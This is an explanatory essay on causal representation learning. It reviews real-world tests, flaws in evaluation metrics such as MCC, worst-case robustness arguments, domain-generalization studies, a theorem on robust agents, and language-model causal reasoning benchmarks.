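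### A test on a real optical system

Researchers usually test their methods on synthetic data generated to fit their own assumptions. In *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025) instead used a real light tunnel containing a lamp with adjustable red, green and blue light, two rotating polarizing filters, a camera and several sensors. The five causal variables are the brightness of each color and the angle of each filter. The researchers set all five, so they knew the true values. They tested one method from each of three families.

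- Contrastive causal representation learning, which Schölkopf helped to develop, uses images from environments with different interventions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.285 for recovering the variables from real images and 0.891 on simulated ones. It also produced very different causal graphs each time the researchers ran it on the real images.
- A multiview method compares images with sensor readings that share some of the same causes. It recovered the lamp's colours but not the filter angles, even though two of the sensors measured those angles almost perfectly.
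- CITRIS learns from sequences in which the program knows the target of each intervention. Its learned variables explained on average only 9% of the variation in the causal variables they were supposed to match. On simulated data the figure was 12%.

An ordinary network trained with the right answers could recover all five variables from the images, so the images did contain the necessary information. Gamella and colleagues attribute the contrastive method's failure to noise. The method assumes that the same causes always produce the same image, but the real lamp flickers and the camera adds errors. The researchers cannot say whether the other two methods failed because of false assumptions or training difficulties, since both methods did about as badly on simulated data.

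A computer program chose the lamp and filter settings, so the causal relations among them were artificial, and the experiment could only test assumptions about the mixing function. The results do not refute any theorem. But the apparatus is much simpler than a street or a hospital, so a method that fails on it is unlikely to work in either.

### Scores that can mislead

Even the contrastive method's score of 0.891 on simulated images does not by itself show that the method separated the true variables. The score is a mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs each learned variable with a true one and averages the strengths of their correlations. If S₁ and S₂ are independent with equal variances and a program returns 2S₁ + S₂ and S₁ + 2S₂, the MCC is 0.89 even though both results are mixtures. If S₁ and S₂ have a correlation of 0.9, the MCC rises to 0.99.

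Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove in *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026) that the MCC approaches 1 as the true variables become highly correlated, even if the learned variables are still mixtures of the true ones. This is a serious flaw for causal representation learning, because causally related variables are usually correlated. The MCC also gave a perfect score to an encoder that kept one factor and dropped all the others. When the number of learned variables was half the number of samples, pure noise scored 0.83.

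Every metric they tested failed in at least one common situation. The most robust was R², the share of variation in the true variables that the learned ones predict, but it does not distinguish separate variables from linear mixtures of them. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) had already found that different metrics of disentanglement sometimes give conflicting results. These problems mostly cast doubt on reported successes. They do not account for the contrastive method's low score of 0.285, because the flaws that Joshi and colleagues found in the MCC mostly inflate scores.

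Better benchmarks may help. *CausalVerse* (2025) offers realistic simulated scenes with known causal variables, though a simulation cannot reproduce every defect of a real camera.

### Can anyone check the assumptions?

A user who needs a program to find the causal variables cannot inspect them to check whether the theorem's conditions hold. She may not know how many variables there are, whether an intervention affected only one of them, or whether two different states of the world can produce the same image. A wrong representation can fit the data perfectly, so she cannot rely on a good fit to show that the conditions hold. Ng and colleagues write that the usual assumptions about environments often fail in real problems. Yao and colleagues cite an ecology project whose researchers had several views of their subjects and could perform some interventions, yet found that no existing method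 for using multiple views or interventions directly applied.

One reply is that the theorems show which data to collect. Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the variables a program can extract, and their level of detail, depend on the shifts and interventions available to it. A biologist who can switch off several genes at once could use Lee and colleagues' condition to decide which combinations to try. This reply works well for laboratories, although some standard techniques, such as RNA interference, only weaken a gene's dependence on its causes instead of cutting it. It is little help to someone with a million photographs from the internet, who did not choose the interventions and may not know which environment each photograph came from.

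Even a correct representation may not be useful. Joshi and colleagues give the example of an electrical circuit in which temperature, resistance, current and voltage can be measured. Temperature determines resistance, and resistance and current together determine voltage, so a program that recovers only temperature and current has lost no information. But an engineer may want all four, depending on what she is trying to do.

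The evidence that separating the factors is useful is mixed. In their 2018 study, Locatello and colleagues could not confirm that better-separated factors let a program learn later tasks from fewer examples. In the 2020 study of paired images, Locatello and colleagues found their representations useful for several tasks, including abstract reasoning, and under some kinds of distribution shift. Theory alone cannot establish whether separation helps, because S₁ and S₂ contain exactly the same information as R₁ and R₂. With enough labelled data from a fixed distribution, a flexible program could learn equally well from either pair.

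## Whether causal structure beats training on more varied data

Separating the causal variables can therefore pay off only when labelled data are scarce or the distribution changes. For changing distributions, Schölkopf and colleagues define robustness by the worst case. Let 𝒫 be the set of distributions that some chosen set of interventions could produce in a causal graph. The most robust predictor g is the one that minimizes

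max over P in 𝒫 of E_P[ loss(Y, g(X)) ]

which is its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set.

An invented example shows what this implies. A doctor wants to estimate the severity of a disease, Y, from a patient's exposure to its cause, C, and the strength of a symptom, E. Let

Y := C + U and E := sY + V

where C, U and V are independent standard normal variables, and s is how strongly the disease produces the symptom. In the hospital that supplied the training data, s is 1, and the best rule is to take the average of C and E. A more cautious doctor ignores the symptom and uses C alone. The table gives the mean squared error of both rules in hospitals where s differs, for instance because patients take a drug that suppresses the symptom.

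| Value of s | Cause only | Average of cause and symptom |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (training) | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.875 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1 | 36.5 |

If s can take any value, the cause-only rule has the lowest worst-case error, because the error of any fixed linear rule that uses the symptom can grow without limit. But if s always lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the averaging rule's error never exceeds 0.875. So even by the group's own definition, the cause-only rule is best only if large shifts are possible.

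In practice, a learner has data from only some of the environments in 𝒫 and minimizes the worst loss among those. If s was between 0.5 and 1.5 in every training hospital, the data don't show that the symptom is unreliable. The error is then 36.5 at a new hospital where s is 10, and it grows without limit as s increases. More patients from the original hospitals would not reveal the problem.

Schölkopf and colleagues interpret several common techniques as approximations to the worst-case goal. Pre-training on a large, diverse dataset covers more of 𝒫, though it helps only if the data contain information about the distributions on which the model will later be used. Data augmentation, such as rotating or shifting training images, adds artificial interventions. Both usually minimize the average loss, which can be low even when the worst-case loss is high. If s is 1 in 99 hospitals and 0 in one,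 the averaging rule has a mean error of 0.51 across all 100 hospitals but an error of 1.5 in the hospital where s is 0.

### Why not train one huge model?

Schölkopf and colleagues themselves raise the obvious alternative, which is to train a huge model on an environment's dynamics under all possible interventions and expect it to generalize to any it has not seen. They give three replies.

One argument for causal structure is that nobody can verify in advance that the training data are diverse enough, so the error under an unseen shift may still be arbitrarily large. But causal models have the same problem. A rule that predicts illness only from its causes also fails if a new strain changes how exposure leads to illness, and old data cannot rule that out. A causal model's guarantee covers only the interventions its designers specified, and they may have missed some.

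Schölkopf and colleagues' point that causal assumptions are explicit is stronger. A doctor can object to an arrow in a causal graph, but she cannot easily find out which assumptions are built into a neural network. They add that when the causal assumptions are valid, a learner that does not use them should do worse. That is plausible when data are limited, but the disadvantage should shrink with data from more environments. A learner that relies on false assumptions may also do worse than one that uses fewer assumptions.

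Finally, a model that handles every intervention in one environment may have to work in another with slightly different dynamics. With separate modules, it could keep the parts that still apply. *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* (2020) supports this for models of one cause and one effect, finding that the causal model adapts much faster when the intervention is on the cause, as in the weather example. This is a good argument for modular knowledge, but it doesn't show whether engineers have to build the modules in or ordinary training can produce them.

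### Early tests on images

In 2021 Schölkopf and colleagues said future research should provide compelling evidence that causal methods outperform non-causal ones on real-world tasks. An earlier comparison by Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020), had been discouraging. They tested nine training methods on seven image datasets, each with several environments. They trained networks on all but one environment, tested them on the one left out, and repeated the whole study three times, for a total of 45,900 networks.

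Their baseline was ordinary training, which pools the data and minimizes the average error. The method closest to the causal argument was invariant risk minimization (IRM), which looks for features for which the same classifier works best in every training environment. The table shows each method's accuracy. "Tuned" refers to the data the researchers used to choose settings such as the learning rate.

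| | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| All seven datasets, tuned on training environments | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Colored MNIST, tuned on training environments | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Colored MNIST, tuned on the test environment | 58.5% | 70.2% |

No method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. In Colored MNIST, the colour of a handwritten digit predicts its label to a different degree in each environment, which is the kind of shift IRM was designed for. IRM did much better there, but only when the researchers tuned it with data from the test environment, which someone facing an unknown shift could not do. In the other six datasets, the environment changes how the images look but probably not which label suits a given image, so ordinary training is a sensible choice.

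In *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (2021), Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, including Schölkopf, examined whether networks learn how each factor, such as an object's size, affects an image. They trained more than 2,000 models using 17 approaches. In one test, they trained networks on small and medium-sized objects, then had them estimate the size of large ones. All the approaches did poorly on such tests, and their estimates tended towards the average of the training data.

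Methods designed to separate the factors did no better than ordinary supervised networks. Schott and colleagues point out that one reason is that identifiability theorems apply only to the training distribution. An encoder that correctly separates size from colour for small objects may still represent large ones arbitrarily. When the researchers instead supplied a perfectly separated representation of the test images, predictions were almost perfect (R² of at least 0.99), so the right variables would have solved the problem, but no method could find them outside the range of the training data.

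Two other findings favour the huge-model proposal. When only one factor was outside its training range, the networks still estimated most of the other factors well, so they were fairly modular though nobody had designed them to be. On the most realistic dataset, pre-training on other images also seemed to help. But these networks were tiny by the standards of 2026, so their failures are weak evidence about current models.

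### Do causal features generalize better?

The most direct challenge came from the Tübingen institute itself. *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) used tabular data about people, where the variables are already known and don't have to be extracted from pixels. Nastl and Hardt later changed the title to *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* but kept the same conclusion.

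They studied 16 prediction tasks in areas such as health, employment and voting. For each, they consulted research and sorted the features by their relation to the outcome. In predicting diabetes, for example, they counted education and past smoking as causal. They called obesity "arguably causal" because diabetes treatment can also cause weight gain. They counted high blood pressure as anticausal because diabetes raises the risk of it. They then trained 42,000 models on different sets of features and tested them in new domains, which for the diabetes task were different racial groups.

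Models with all the features had the highest accuracy in new domains on all 16 tasks, within the margin of error. Models with only causal features often did little more than predict the most common outcome. Their accuracy usually fell at least as much between domains as that of models with all the features, so they weren't more stable either. In all five tasks that had anticausal features, adding those to the causal ones improved accuracy in new domains. IRM and similar methods did no better than standard models trained on the arguably causal features.

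Nastl and Hardt do not think this refutes the theory, which guarantees protection against the worst case when features may shift by any amount. Natural shifts are often milder, and in the disease example the averaging rule beats the cause-only rule whenever s is between about 0.4 and 2.6. The theory also assumes that the data include every direct cause of the outcome, which is unrealistic for something like income. But they argue that advocates of causal methods now bear the burden of proof and must find real benchmarks where the methods succeed.

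Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, reply that many of the supposedly causal features were not stable. In the income task, for instance, the relation of birthplace and race to income changed considerably between domains, while many non-causal features were stably related to the outcome. Either Nastl and Hardt misjudged which features were causal or there were hidden common causes. When Machlanski and colleagues simulated data in which the non-causal features reversed their relation to the outcome, the causal predictor performed best.

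The reply defends the theory but makes it harder to use. Nastl and Hardt consulted the literature and a medical practitioner, and they checked that adding or removing single features rarely changed the result. If these steps don't find stable causes, most users won't find them either. A user who can measure which features are stable across domains could select those without asking whether they are causal.

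*How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (Kostin, Jalaldoust and colleagues, 2026) works out when partial causal knowledge helps someone with plenty of data from one population and a few labelled examples from another. Suppose doctors want to predict skin cancer in a population with different skin tones. They know that one symptom will look different, but not whether a second will. Their causal knowledge leaves two candidate prediction rules, one with the second symptom and one without it, and they use the few new examples to choose between them.

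For linear rules, the doctors need roughly 1/Δ new examples, where Δ is the difference in expected error between the wrong candidate and the better one. With far fewer, no algorithm can reliably pick the better rule. Learning d coefficients from the new population alone takes on the order of d/ε examples to get within ε of the lowest possible error. If Δ is large enough and the old data are plentiful, causal knowledge can cut this to the order of d. With 20 features and ε = 0.01, that is a reduction from about 2,000 examples to 20, ignoring constants. Large shifts make Δ large, so causal knowledge is most useful when conditions change a lot, which fits both the theory and Nastl and Hardt's results.

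### A theorem about robust agents

Richens and Everitt (2024) show in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that, under certain conditions, a system cannot be robust without any causal knowledge, which none of these experiments could establish. Their agent observes part of its environment and makes a decision, and the result depends on the decision and the state of the environment. The agent's regret is how far its expected result falls short of the best possible one. They prove that if the agent has low regret under a sufficiently large set of interventions, its decisions are enough to work out an approximate causal model of the environment, or an exact one if its regret is zero.

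The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent switches decisions. Suppose an agent gains 1 by carrying an umbrella in the rain and loses 1 by carrying it when it is dry. An observer tells the agent that someone will seed the clouds, except that with probability q the day will be kept dry instead. If p is the chance of rain after seeding, the overall chance of rain is (1 − q)p, and a perfect agent leaves the umbrella at home once this falls below one half. If it switches at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.8. By asking similar questions about days without seeding, the observer can learn whether seeding affects rain and by how much. Richens and Everitt extend this to whole networks of variables, including ones the agent never observes.

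The theorem's conditions are demanding. The agent must do well under every intervention that sets or transforms a variable, and under every random mixture of such interventions, although it may be told which intervention has occurred. The best decision must depend on the environment, and the decision must not affect the parts of the environment that determine the outcome. That last condition excludes most robots, but *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the theorem to decisions that affect the environment. The theorem also has exceptions for finely tuned environments, and an imperfect agent may miss weak causal links.

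*General agents contain world models* (2025) compares an agent that can cope with changes to its environment with one that can pursue many different goals in an unchanging environment. The second agent must have learned to predict the effects of its actions, but the first needs strictly more knowledge.

This result is the best support so far for the claim that causality is necessary, and Richens and Everitt present it as a justification for causal representation learning. But it applies to any agent, whatever its training or architecture. A huge network that passed the test would have causal knowledge even if its designers had not built in any causal structure. The theorem guarantees only that an observer could reconstruct this knowledge from the agent's behaviour, so the network need not represent it as separate variables or modules.

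The theorem implies that if the training data do not determine the causal structure, as with the storks and the birth rate, no algorithm can learn to handle every shift from those data alone, however large the model. An agent that only has to handle a few kinds of shift may need much less causal knowledge.

### What language models have learned

Language models are the closest thing to the huge model of 2021. In 2023, Schölkopf, Jin and others introduced Corr2Cause, a benchmark that tests these models' causal reasoning. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025) explains that people learn some causal facts from experience, such as that a hot stove burns, and derive others by formal reasoning. Corr2Cause has over 200,000 examples that test only formal reasoning.

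Each question lists which variables are correlated and asks whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and B are each correlated with C but not with each other. If there are no hidden variables, A and B must both cause C, because any other causal structure would normally make them correlated. Suppose instead that A and B are correlated but become independent once C is known. Then C may cause both, or A may cause B through C, or B may cause A through C, so it does not follow that A causes C. As *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) notes, a model has to consider every causal graph that fits the facts.

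According to *Structured Thinking Matters* (2025), the original study tested 17 models, including GPT-4, and none did well. Some older models answered "no" almost every time and scored below 5% on F1, a measure that penalizes both missed causes and false alarms. Models trained specifically for the task did better, but lost much of their accuracy when the researchers altered the questions. *Structured Thinking Matters* concludes that bigger models and generic training are not enough. The scores are too old to establish whether that is true of 2026 models.

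More recent tests are different and harder to compare. *CausalDS* (2026) tests whether AI agents can estimate causal effects from data. Some of its problems involve an instrumental variable, which influences the treatment and can affect the outcome only through the treatment. For example, a lottery that decides who is offered a vaccine lets an analyst estimate the vaccine's effect even if health-conscious people are more likely to accept it. GPT-6 passed 100% of the hard problems of this type, Fable 77.3%, Opus 56.1% and Gemini 30.3%. On a more realistic set, GPT-6 passed 95.2%, but the average for the 12 models was 51.8%.

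So at least one general-purpose model is now very good at a standard form of causal analysis. This does not make it robust, since an agent may analyse other people's data correctly and still misjudge a new situation it faces itself. Some models also rely on familiar words. *Caliper* (2026) compares answers to causal questions with and without meaningful variable names. Without them, the accuracy of Phi-3-mini, a small model, fell from 64.8% to 58.6% on one benchmark and from 69.0% to 46.4% on another. Across models, accuracy fell sharply on questions about vaccines and smoking, where a model can recall the answer, but fell only slightly or rose on some less familiar topics.

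Training on interventions may reduce this dependence. *Scaling Causal Reasoning with Increasingly Complex Causal Simulators* (2026) reports on a language model trained to answer questions about simulated causal systems with nonsense variable names. The model improved on systems it had not seen, including medical ones, and on questions in plain language instead of code. This result supports the huge-model proposal on a small scale. But the training data came from structural causal models that people had written, so it also supports the group's view that causal concepts are useful in training.

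The meaning of the 2021 forecast that deep learning may need causal ideas to become versatile is open to interpretation. GPT-6's success on *CausalDS* counts against the forecast if it meant that engineers would have to build causal variables and modules into their systems, at least as far as the model's design is publicly known. The forecast has held up better if it meant that systems would have to learn from interventions. The text that language models learn from includes the results of many experiments, and reinforcement learning lets the models try actions and learn from the consequences. Schölkopf and colleagues wrote in 2021 that reinforcement learning is closer to causal research than most machine learning is, because it sometimes estimates the effects of interventions directly.
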